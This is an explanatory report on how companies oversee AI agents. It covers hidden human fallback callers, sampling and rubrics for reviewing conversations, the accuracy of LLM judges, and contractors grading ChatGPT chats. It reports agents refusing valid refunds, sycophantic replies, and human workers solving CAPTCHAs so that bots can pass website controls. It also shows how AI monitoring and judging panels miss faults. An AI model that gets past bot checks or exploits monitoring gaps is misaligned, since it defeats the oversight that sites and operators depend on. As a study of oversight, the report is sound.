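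In November, Meta made Muse's phone-calling feature available to all paying US subscribers, whose plans start at $20 a month. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, says Muse handles the conversation and mentions no human callers. Google's similar feature shows users a live transcript and lets them take over the call, which requires no contractor but means they have to stay near the phone.

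### Startups that plan for it

*Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a CNBC report, describes three smaller companies that use people by design.

Dazzle AI, run by the former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, uses leading AI models to find service providers such as roofers, but passes certain tasks to human contractors. Mayer described a customer who was replacing a roof, repairing a broken window and buying a glass tabletop at the same time. The agent confused the two pieces of glass and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. Dazzle's software flagged the task, and a person cleared up the confusion in seconds. Mayer said the agent would have used an absurd amount of computing on the problem and might never have found a good answer.

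Duckbill sells human help to companies that build agents. Their software sends Duckbill the tasks an agent is likely to struggle with, and Duckbill splits these into small pieces that an average adult can do reliably. Its chief executive, Meghan Joyce, compares the model to Uber's and says the company then tracks what happens.

Splitting up a task could help with privacy, because a worker who only has to ask a courier for a Thursday slot doesn't need to read the customer's messages. But that worker also can't tell if the agent has picked the wrong order. The person at Dazzle had to see enough of the customer's projects to know that there were two pieces in order to fix the confusion over the glass. A company that wants fallback workers to notice faults therefore has to show them more than the task requires and justify that to its customers.

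The third company, Wajo AI, has people make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. When a business hangs up on an AI and a person then calls, the business gets the human caller it wanted. But if a person solves a CAPTCHA and software carries on from there, the human fallback has let a bot past the website's control.

### Earlier services

Facebook (now Meta) began testing an assistant named M in its Messenger app in 2015. The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook's new personal assistant* described it at launch as a combination of AI and human employees, so the company's use of people was no secret. Facebook called these workers "trainers", which suggests that it expected the software to take over more of their work, but Stanciuc reports that M never got beyond about 30% automation and that Facebook closed it in 2018.

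Presto Automation sold a voice agent that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In 2023 it revealed that about 70% of orders needed help from off-site workers, some of them in the Philippines, according to TechSpot. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed US companies tell investors, issued an order against Presto for claiming that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, when most orders needed a person. The regulator imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances. The order protected investors but did not require anyone to tell drive-through customers who was listening to them.

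The shopping app Nate claimed that AI completed its customers' purchases, but according to the US Department of Justice, hundreds of workers in the Philippines and Romania completed many of them by hand. Nate's founder faces fraud charges.

In *HUMAN_FALLBACK*, an essay in the magazine n+1, Laura Preston described working as an operator for Brenda, an agent that answered questions about flats to rent. Operators monitored Brenda's conversations around the clock. When Brenda went off script, an operator wrote the next message in Brenda's style, ideally so well that the person looking for a flat never noticed. The company recruited people with literary training for this work.

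The software was supposed to pick up the operators' phrasing over time, but Preston came to suspect that the job was instead teaching the operators to think like a bot. This is one person's account, but it describes a real difficulty for oversight. A company that asks workers to sound exactly like its agent for hours is training them to continue the agent's conversation rather than question it.

### When a rescue counts as oversight

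A fallback worker who books the courier has helped one customer. This counts as overseeing the agent only if someone records why the agent failed and the record reaches a person who can change the agent or stop it from attempting such tasks. Otherwise the agent will fail in the same way again, and another worker will quietly complete the task.

Hidden rescues can also make the agent look much better than it is. Suppose the agent completes a share *a* of its tasks alone, the software catches a share *c* of the failures, and workers complete a share *w* of the tasks they receive. The overall success rate is then

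*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*.

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the software catches 90% of failures, workers complete 97% of the tasks they are sent, and the software never sends them a task the agent could have done.

| Tasks the agent completes alone, per 100 | Tasks sent to workers | Overall successes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 18 | 97 |
| 60 | 36 | 95 |
| 40 | 54 | 92 |

The agent's own success rate halves between the first row and the last, while the overall rate falls by only five points. The rate of failures that customers experience triples, from about 3 in 100 to 8, but a manager could easily attribute that to a bad week. The workers' queue also triples, and is the clearest warning.

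A manager should therefore look at the agent's unaided success rate and the number of tasks sent to people, as well as the overall success rate. Meta's vice president evidently had separate figures for human and AI calls, which is a good start. When an outside supplier provides the workers, the company's contract needs to require the supplier to report these numbers. A supplier that charges by the task would earn more as the agent got worse, so it would have little reason to report the decline.

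The workers' notes are useful too, because a count can't show what went wrong. A conversation designer can learn what to change from a note like "Courier needs the parcel's weight, agent didn't have it," which takes a few seconds to type. But if the company measures workers only by completed tasks, they will probably skip the note.

### The case for using people

The companies have a good argument for human help. Shivani Poddar, who runs Wajo AI, says people will stop using agents that can't finish tasks. Most customers who want a haircut on Friday probably care more about the appointment than about who made the call. Meta can fairly say it tested the feature on its own employees to find problems before release, and they found several within about a week.

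These are arguments for using people, not for hiding them. Facebook was open about M's human workers from the start. One reason to hide them is to avoid embarrassment. A Meta employee who opposed the feature predicted coverage along the lines of "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans." In *Meta Muse is People*, Siegler (2026) expects more such mixtures of people and software, but thinks discovering hidden callers damages trust in a product whose maker had promised to keep data walled off. RentAHuman, by contrast, advertises itself as a marketplace where AI agents openly hire people for errands such as inspecting a shopfront.

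### What disclosure would have to tell the customer

Most importantly, before customers hand over their details, they need to know that a person will do the task, ideally at the moment of the request. For example, the company could tell them, "A person at one of our contractors will make this call. They will see your name, your phone number and the reason for the appointment." The tester at Meta heard about the human caller only afterwards and could no longer decide what to share.

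That notice covers who does the work and what they can see. A sentence in the terms of service saying that people sometimes review conversations is no substitute, because reading a stored chat, as some contractors do for ChatGPT, is different from phoning a clinic on the customer's behalf. The customer should also be able to find out how long the contractor's employer keeps the information.

Disclosure is of little use if the customer has no choice. One Meta employee wrote that even with a clear notice, they wouldn't be comfortable with a human caller in many situations. Customers should be able to refuse and should be told what happens if they do, perhaps that the agent will try by itself and may fail. A setting that the customer chooses once is probably enough for booking a haircut, but the agent should ask each time for a doctor's appointment.

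Afterwards, the transcript should show which parts a person handled. Customers can then report a contractor's misconduct as misconduct, and the company can tell it apart from a software fault.

A business that buys an agent needs to know how often people step in and how the vendor counts those interventions. Presto's 70% could include anything from a corrected word to a whole order taken by a person. Workers in India reportedly reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 purchases at Amazon's cashierless shops in 2022, a figure Amazon has disputed. A buyer could ask the vendor to run a sample of tasks without human help and report how many the agent finished correctly.

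## Reviewing finished conversations

By the time a reviewer reads the furniture customer's conversation, the customer has left without a refund. But the reviewer has time to look up the return rule and can discover that the agent has been refusing valid returns all week. The reviewer will see the conversation only if someone picks it out of the thousands the agent handled.

Contact centres reviewed their human staff like this long before they had agents. According to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), trained evaluators typically audited less than 5% of calls, checking, for example, whether the worker had acknowledged the customer's concern. A few calls are often enough to coach a worker who has a bad habit, but they are less useful for reviewing an agent that answers thousands of delivery questions correctly and gets one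 unusual kind of refund wrong every time.

The procedure is much the same for agents. Reviewers choose some conversations, grade them against written questions, check that their grades agree with each other's, and record each fault with its cause.

### Choosing what to read

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of faulty conversations in the sample is a fair estimate of the share overall. A random sample can also turn up problems nobody thought to look for, but it often misses rare ones.

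Take an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000. Reviewers read a random 2%, or 2,000 conversations, and on average find two of the 100 faulty ones. Each faulty conversation has a 98% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them do is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The reviewers will therefore find nothing seriously wrong in about one month out of eight. This gives a manager little reassurance, because after reading 2,000 conversations without finding a fault, the reviewers can be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 150 faulty ones that month.

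Stratified sampling means dividing the conversations into groups and deciding how many to read from each. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations involve refunds, and that 80 of the 100 faults are among them. If reviewers read 1,000 refund conversations and 1,000 others, they will find about 16 faults, compared with about two in a random sample of 2,000. But the company has to guess where the faults are. If all 100 are outside the refund group, only 1,000 of the conversations reviewers read could contain one, and the chance of missing every fault rises from 13% to 35%.

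The company also has to weight each group by its size before it reports a fault rate. Without weighting, sixteen faults in 2,000 conversations would give a rate of 0.8%, eight times the true figure.

Alert-driven samples consist of conversations flagged by a signal such as a complaint, a low rating or an angry message. Reviewers usually find the most faults per hour of reading in these samples. But the samples miss whatever doesn't set off the alert, including the polite customer on day 20, and they can't show how common a fault is. If reviewers found 40 faults last month and 60 this month, the agent may have got worse, or someone may have made the alert more sensitive.

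A sensible programme mixes these methods. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, where an AI model does most of the reviewing. Software first scores how suspicious each conversation looks. The system can inspect only a limited number more closely, so it picks the most suspicious, some near the cut-off, and some that scored low or belong to rare types. Inspecting only the most suspicious would prevent the scoring software from learning about the kinds of fault it overlooks, while choosing at random would use most of the capacity on conversations with nothing wrong.

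Keeta calculates its fault rate by dividing the faults it confirms by all conversations in the period, including those nobody inspected. Jiang and colleagues explain that this rate is a minimum, because uninspected conversations count in the total but can't add to the faults. A manager who sees "2% faulty" on a dashboard should ask whether the figure is a minimum like this one or an estimate from a random sample.

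*MATRI* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about maternal health. In a weekly review, the team removes duplicates and greetings, then looks for missed emergencies, needless escalations, calculation errors and similar problems. The team uses these reviews to find recurring faults, not to calculate an overall safety rate.

### Grading a conversation

A rubric is a written list of questions with rules for answering them. "Was the agent helpful?" is a poor question because two sensible people can answer it differently. "Did the agent give the return period that applied that day?" has a right answer, and the reviewer can look it up. The furniture shop's rubric might begin like this:

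| Question | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Did the customer get what they were entitled to? | The order and the shop's current policy |
| Was everything the agent told the customer about the policy true that day? | The policy itself, not the agent's article about it |
| Did the agent do what it told the customer it had done? | The log of refunds, bookings and other actions |
| Did the agent ask for anything twice or contradict itself? | The whole conversation |
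| Did the agent hand over when it should have? | The shop's escalation rules |

A reviewer would catch the wrong refusal on day 20 by asking the question about policy, but would approve it if they instead checked the agent's answer against the agent's own article.

Reviewers should grade whole conversations rather than single messages. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta reviews agents that answer customers for other businesses. These agents' most damaging faults, such as asking for information the customer has already given or going back on an earlier promise, don't show up in any one message.

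Meta's rubric also separates failures by who can fix them, which is more useful to Meta and the merchant than a grade of "bad conversation." If the agent had the delivery times and got them wrong, Meta has to improve the agent. If the merchant never supplied them, a better model won't help, and Meta has to ask the merchant for them.

Some conversations don't contain enough evidence for a verdict, so reviewers need a way to record that. At Keeta, a case that the system can't confirm counts as neither a pass nor a failure. If reviewers must choose pass or fail, the fault rate will partly reflect their guesses.

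Reviewers of phone agents also need the recording. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, report that speech recognition struggled mostly with names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, which an agent needs to find an order. Their reviewers followed each recognition error to the point where the agent recovered, if it did. This took 24 to 36 minutes per case, so a reviewer finished only 10 to 15 a day. Answering one yes-or-no question about a short text chat would take far less time.

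### Checking that reviewers agree

A conversation's grade can depend on who reviews it, so companies have two reviewers grade some conversations independently. Many then report the percentage of conversations on which the two agreed, but that percentage can be very misleading.

Suppose two reviewers grade the same 100 conversations. Each fails five of them, and they agree on 94. That sounds excellent, but the numbers work out like this:

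| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A passes** | 92 | 3 |
| **Reviewer A fails** | 3 | 2 |

At least one reviewer saw a fault in eight conversations, but the reviewers agreed on only two of those. Nearly all their agreement comes from conversations in which no reviewer saw a fault. Even if they had never failed the same conversation, they would have agreed 90% of the time.

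Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer failed a random 5%. They would then both fail a conversation 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both pass it 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, which adds up to 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gupta and colleagues, who built Nubank's agents, regard values above 0.8 as a reason for confidence.

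The gap between percent agreement and kappa is just as large in practice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had two language models sort 10,000 ChatGPT conversations by type of failure. The models agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.52 overall and 0.37 when averaged across the types.

Potts and Sudhof then gave the models a short list of signals from each conversation, such as signs of frustration, instead of the transcript. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.81. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the judgments were more accurate, since two judges who read the same short list have less to disagree about.

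Agreement can even fall when reviewers improve. Luo and Gao point out that reviewers who give almost every conversation the same grade will nearly always agree, but once they start noticing the exceptions, they will disagree about some of them. A company therefore also needs some conversations whose correct grades have been carefully established, usually by its most experienced people. Meta adds such conversations to reviewers' ordinary queues without telling them, and has moved reviewers to other work more than 70 times after regular tests of this kind.

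### Recording the fault

A low grade alone doesn't provide enough information to repair the agent. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) recommends recording the question, the language, the model's settings, the version of the prompt, the risk and the reviewer's notes. Without the prompt version, nobody can tell later whether a fault began before or after a change to the prompt.

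The cause is harder to record. Keeta's system sorts causes into the model's behaviour, a wrong or unclear procedure or prompt, a broken tool or connection, an outage, and a mistake in the review. The last category is useful, for example, when a reviewer fails the agent for following a rule the reviewer didn't know about. The company should then correct the grade and leave the agent unchanged.

To find the cause, Keeta reruns the conversation where it can, changing one part at a time. If the agent still refuses the refund with a different model but approves it with a corrected article, the article probably caused the refusal. When the system can't isolate a cause, it records the cause as unknown. This is better than a confident guess because whoever repairs the agent will start from this entry, and a wrong one could lead them to spend days rewriting a prompt that was fine.

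### Having an AI judge read everything

Software companies now offer products that grade every conversation automatically. Smith's *Building Trust in AI Agents* advertises a Cisco product that evaluates "100% of customer interactions". These products use an AI judge, a language model that receives the transcript and the rubric and returns a grade with reasons. Ideally, the judge also receives the order records and policies.

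The agent in the earlier example has 100,000 conversations a month and 100 serious faults. A good judge might catch 90% of the faulty conversations and wrongly flag only 2% of the good ones.

| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Reviewers who read all 2,088 flagged conversations find 90 faults, compared with two in a random sample of about the same size, so the judge is well worth having. But 96% of the flags are false alarms, about 22 for every real fault, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 22 flags may be quick to dismiss the next one. Reducing the rate of false flags from 2% to 1% would nearly halve the number of conversations to review.

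The 10 missed faults are a bigger problem for oversight, because they are spread among 97,912 conversations that nobody has a reason to open. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, reviewers must read a share *f* of those conversations such that

1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.95.

That gives *f* ≈ 0.26, or about 25,000 conversations. If they read a more realistic 2,000, they have about a four in five chance of finding no missed faults, which would make the judge look perfect.

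A cheaper check is to run the judge on conversations that the company already knows are faulty and count how many it flags. Complaints are a good source of these conversations. The check covers only the kinds of fault that somebody has noticed before, so the company should still read some unflagged conversations each month.

An agent's own model shouldn't judge its conversations, since it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. In *AI Agents Are in Your Contact Center* (Fisher, 2026), a sponsored interview, Dave Rennyson of SuccessKPI compares self-review to "letting your builder complete his own home inspections". His company sells quality-management software, but the comparison is fair. Keeta uses a different company's model to inspect its agent.

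### How closely judges match people

Kappa can make a good judge look bad when faults are rare. The judge in the example catches nine faults in ten, but its kappa against the true grades is only about 0.08. Luo and Gao therefore prefer what they call the net detection rate, which is the share of faulty conversations the judge flags minus the share of good ones it wrongly flags. For this judge it is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. A rate of zero means the judge is no better than chance. But a reader can't tell from 0.88 that the judge raised 1,998 false alarms, so it is best to report both error rates separately.

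A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which conversations are checked. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tested a judge of software that turns questions into database queries. The judge's kappa with people was 0.42 on a random sample but 0.04 on cases it had flagged, so a vendor could accurately report either figure.

Language-model judges do best on narrow questions with clear answers. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), people and six language models answered written rubric questions about replies in spoken conversations. Across 1,712 grades, the models' agreement with people (kappa) ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) split each agent's task into subgoals and reports values of 0.84 to 0.92. However, the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which would have raised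 those values.

In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants that deal with several speakers, the judge's agreement with human graders (kappa) was 0.63, slightly above the 0.56 between the graders. However, the graders could see the judge's evidence, which may have influenced them.

If people can't agree on a grade, a judge has no clear grade to match. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people graded each message, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the messages. On those messages, a judge that chose between two grades scored 0.93 for matching the people's grades, while one that used a rating scale scored 0.63. Two options are easier to match by chance, but the result is still a good reason to write rubrics as yes-or-no questions.

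Results from working customer-service systems are worse. Meta had used a panel of AI judges alongside human reviewers for over a year before it first compared the panel's grades on live conversations with those of independent auditors. The panel's net detection rate for whether the agent itself was at fault was −0.022, no better than chance. Each part of the panel had looked acceptable when tested separately, and the people working with it had been making up for its mistakes.

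After repeated audits and revisions, that rate rose to 0.55. The rate for whether the business had failed to supply information rose from 0.299 to 0.686. At the final audit, people working with the judges' help scored 0.611 and 0.553 on the same two questions, better than the judges on the first and worse on the second. Even at 0.55, if the true share of conversations with an agent fault fell by 10 percentage points, the judges' figures would show a fall of only about 5.5 points.

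Luo and Gao also compared how judges, reviewers and a combination of the two graded whether the agent had completed the customer's task. In the combined method, a reviewer and the judge grade each conversation separately, and a more experienced reviewer settles any disagreement after seeing both grades and the judge's reasons.

| | Judge alone | Reviewer alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A:** correct when marked complete | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |
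| **Agent A:** completed tasks recognised | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| **Agent A:** all grades correct | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| **Agent B:** correct when marked complete | 55.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| **Agent B:** completed tasks recognised | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |
| **Agent B:** all grades correct | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Reviewers alone were right only about half the time when they marked a task as complete. A company that measures its judge against its reviewers' grades as if they were correct could be training the judge to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

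The combination did best on every measure for both agents, which makes sense if people and judges tend to make different mistakes. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. When the reviewer and the judge make the same mistake, nobody else checks the grade, so a company that copies this arrangement should also audit some of the grades they agree on.

Meta's audits ran into a different problem after several months, when the reviewers' grades began to match the auditors' on everything. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

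Singh and colleagues, at the software company Sprinklr, had three trained people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 grade 242 retail and telecom conversations with voice agents. The people and the models gave similar marks for how efficiently the agents used their turns, but very different marks for safety. For the safe handling of actions that can't be undone, one person's average for the telecom agents was 0.99 out of 1, and the other two people also gave high marks. The two models' averages were 0.20 and 0.19.

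The researchers attribute this partly to an unclear rubric. Passing a customer with a locked SIM card to a person was the safe choice, but the judges sometimes treated this as a failure to finish the task. The judges were more generous than the reviewer about recovery from speech-recognition errors. They gave the telecom agents 0.27 and 0.32 for still reaching the customer's goal, while the reviewer gave 0.05.

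The three human reviewers also disagreed, counting averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns for the agent to recover from an error in one set of telecom conversations. The study compares only averages, which can match even when two graders disagree about every conversation. One reviewer's retail averages were identical to three decimal places across three test conditions, so they provide no independent check on those conditions.

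GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are no longer current. Newer models are probably better at following an error through a long call, but they would still have to guess what an ambiguous rubric means.

### Calibrating a judge

Calibration means adjusting a judge until its grades match careful human ones, then measuring how often it is still wrong. At Nubank, three analysts who knew the business graded each example and explained their reasons in writing, and the majority grade was used. Gupta and colleagues used 70% of these examples to improve the judge's instructions, with software that proposed revisions based on the analysts' explanations. They kept the other 30% for the final test. The test needs separate examples because a judge can do well on the ones used to tune it and badly on new ones.

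The judge's accuracy on whether the agent had properly checked the card-delivery data rose from 58% to 73%. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 57%. On whether the agent had verified what the customer typed, the judge's first version scored 69%, below the 78% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade. Calibration raised its score to 89%, but there were only 90 examples for this question, and the test used about 27 of them. The judge therefore graded only about three more examples correctly than it would have by always giving the most common grade.

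The models also began to agree with each other after calibration. On one question, two of them reached a kappa of 0.95, but the calibrated judge matched the analysts only 82% of the time. Checking a model's judgments against those of other models therefore can't replace checking them against people's.

Judges that make mistakes on individual conversations can still help a company choose between versions of an agent. Across 11 versions of the card-delivery agent, those in which the judges found fewer failures generally got better satisfaction scores from real customers.

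Small improvements in a judge's agreement with human reviewers may be noise. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which is not about customer service, revised a judge's instructions about 50 times and raised this agreement, measured by kappa, from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa could differ by about 0.13 between runs with the same instructions. The researchers changed one thing at a time, ignored small changes in kappa, and rejected revisions that produced the right grade for the wrong reason.

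When a judge and a reviewer disagree at Meta, someone decides whether the judge was wrong, the reviewer was wrong, or the rubric was unclear before changing the judge. For one product, an investigation into slipping standards raised the share of failed conversations that reviewers recognised from 58% to 80%, which changing the judge would not have done.

Once a company knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the judge's overall figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases such a correction on a set of conversations that both people and the judge have graded. The formula is

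true fault rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

For the agent in the example, this gives (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the company has to know the false-flag rate almost exactly. If it thinks the rate is 1.9%, the formula gives 0.21%, more than double the correct figure. If it thinks the rate is 2.1%, the result is negative. To measure the false-flag rate to within 0.1 points, people would have to grade about 75,000 good conversations.

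The correction works much better for common faults. If the agent failed in one in five conversations, the same small mistake would barely change the result. For rare, serious faults, the company should use the judge to find cases and be very cautious about any reported rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises anyone who publishes a corrected figure to include the judge's error rates, the number of human-graded examples and a margin of error. It also warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on two models. For example, if a new version of an agent writes more smoothly, the judge may miss more of its mistakes, and the company could think the agent had improved.

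### What containment and satisfaction scores hide

Many managers see none of these grades and rely on containment and customer satisfaction, which the software reports automatically. Containment counts a customer who gave up as a success, and even Ada, which sells customer-service agents, calls it "deeply misleading".

Confident wrong answers are harder to detect than customers who give up. Suppose the furniture shop's agent promises to collect the broken table for free, which the shop doesn't do. The customer thanks the agent, gives it five stars and leaves. Containment and satisfaction both go up, even though the customer will have a problem when nobody collects the table.

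Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 to try to measure how often people show no sign that something has gone wrong. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no sign of a problem. Often the user left, or accepted a wrong answer that sounded authoritative. Only 12% of the failures were clearly visible from the user's reaction.

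These figures don't apply directly to a furniture shop. People used ChatGPT for everything from fiction to programming, and an AI did the grading. Most of the conversations were also a single question and answer, which gave users little chance to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%, which is still a lot for a company to miss if it waits for complaints. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single questions, the failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

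Satisfaction surveys have a different weakness, which is that most customers, like those on Taobao, don't answer them. Rennyson says the customers who do answer are mostly the happiest and unhappiest, which is plausible, though he sells an alternative to surveys.

Some vendors offer to fill the gap by predicting each customer's satisfaction from the transcript. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), based on 70,000 support conversations, gives examples of wrong predictions. One customer asked, "Why can't I just make a refund from the transactions page?" The wording was neutral, and the model predicted a rating of 4 out of 5, but the customer had given a 1.

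The opposite happens too. According to *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), some customers gave the top rating after receiving only a case number and a promise of a reply within two working days. The model had predicted lower ratings because nothing had been resolved. Both ratings were right in a sense, since the customers were rating how the agent had treated them and couldn't yet know whether the promised reply would solve anything.

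Repeat contacts are also useful, because a company can count them for every conversation without asking the customer anything. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the Taobao experiment, reports that 43% of all chats, most of them handled by people, led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. A company with both a chat agent and a phone line needs to link their records. Otherwise, it will count a customer who gives up on the chat and phones as one success and one new enquiry.

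Customers who give up on an agent may also disappear from its figures. Only 27% of customers surveyed by Gartner (2026) would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If the others phone next time, the people still using the chatbot will increasingly be those it works for, and its satisfaction score could rise even if its answers don't improve.

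## Reading users' chats at the makers of general chatbots

The makers of general chatbots such as ChatGPT have no set rule for checking most replies, like the return period a reviewer at the furniture shop can look up. People ask these chatbots for anything from help with a poem to advice on a failing marriage. The makers still pay people to read some conversations, either to grade the replies and improve the model or to find users who may be about to hurt themselves or someone else.

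### Grading replies in Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) used leaked documents to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes from beginning to end. The contractors rate and criticise the replies. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), they check whether ChatGPT answered the question and look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy. Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong, led OpenAI to withdraw a version of its model in 2025.

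Some of the rules are easy to apply. For example, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but must not claim to have lived a human life, as in "as a chef, I like to...". Two contractors should nearly always agree on whether a reply breaks that rule. They are less likely to agree on whether a reply is condescending. One contractor also complained that the instructions kept changing and often clashed. When the instructions change, the average grade may rise because of the new instructions rather than any improvement in the model.

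The contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy. A polite, fluent reply with a subtly wrong drug dose could therefore do well in Project Lily, so OpenAI has to rely on other checks to catch such errors.

### What the contractors see

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the text through Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points out that OpenAI admits on its page for the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there isn't much context. This is a particular problem in short chats, where it may be unclear whether "Rose" is the user's daughter or a flower.

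Contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may include interests, background, earlier requests and a likely location. If ChatGPT used these memories in its reply, a contractor needs them to judge the reply properly. But a small town, an unusual job and a hobby can together identify someone even without a name. OpenAI could reduce this risk by showing only the memories that the reply used.

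Users can opt out of having their conversations used to improve the models, but few will if they don't know that "improve" can involve a person reading them. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. The news site 404 Media, which published Cox's investigation, asked OpenAI where it told users about this. OpenAI didn't answer before publication, and afterwards pointed to a help page. Its policy does mention that authorised staff and service providers may access content, but users could easily miss this.

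Other companies handle this differently. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review for users who turn the setting on, after removing account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users in a notice that people review some saved chats.

European law may also require OpenAI to tell its users in Europe about the contractors. As Constantin explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that an organisation collecting people's data must inform them before passing it on, even if the recipient can't identify them. On that reading, OpenAI must tell these users even if it removes their usernames.

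### Meta's contractors

Contractors for Meta's chatbots seem to have seen more personal information than those on Project Lily. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes Business Insider's interviews with four people who had reviewed conversations through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr. They saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and selfies and explicit photos from users who treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. They had also worked on similar projects for other companies, and their impression was that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's.

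Meta replied that it limits what contractors see and instructs them on how to handle personal information, much the same answer it later gave about Muse's human callers. It also confirmed that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information. The same difficulty arises with ChatGPT's memories, because nobody can judge whether a reply suits a particular user without knowing something about them.

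The practice is older than language models. In 2019 journalists found contractors listening to recordings from Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. People mostly gave those assistants short commands, but they now tell chatbots much more.

### Contractors who let AI do the grading

OpenAI forbids its contractors to use AI for this work, but some do anyway. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) summarises a second 404 Media investigation. The investigation drew on documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said people had lost their work for using AI, and one called it the surest way to get dismissed, but nobody has published a count.

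A second group of contractors checks the first group's work. They may not use AI detection tools, which are unreliable according to OpenAI's guidelines, or even Grammarly or translation software. They look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work, and they mustn't tell a worker suspected of cheating which signs they noticed. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for honest workers who write quickly and repetitively to defend themselves.

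OpenAI reportedly pays contractors more than $50 an hour to grade conversations because it wants to know how a person would react. A model could grade them for very little money. A contractor who pastes in a model's opinion and passes it off as their own is selling OpenAI something it could have produced itself.

The damage is greatest when both the contractor and the checker do this. Suppose that a careful person misses 30% of flattering replies and a model misses 70%, perhaps because the model was trained to write that way itself. If people's mistakes are independent of each other's and of the model's, the results look like this:

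| Who grades and who checks | Flattering replies that both miss |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| One person and one model | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |
| The same model twice, with the same verdict | 70% |

These numbers are invented. In the last row, the two grades agree perfectly, so a manager who watched agreement would wrongly think quality had improved.

Hidden AI grades also make an AI judge seem more accurate than it is when a company mistakes them for human grades and tests the judge against them. The company may then cut the human review that could have exposed the problem.

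Tech Times UK also warns of "model collapse", in which models repeatedly trained on AI-generated text gradually lose information about the original human writing. Grades are not quite the same as training text, and the users' questions are still real, so the more immediate risk is that ChatGPT learns to give answers that another model rates highly. A contractor who pastes a conversation into an outside tool also compromises the user's privacy by sending the chat to another company.

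### From an automatic flag to a person

Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats and self-harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how those teams work.

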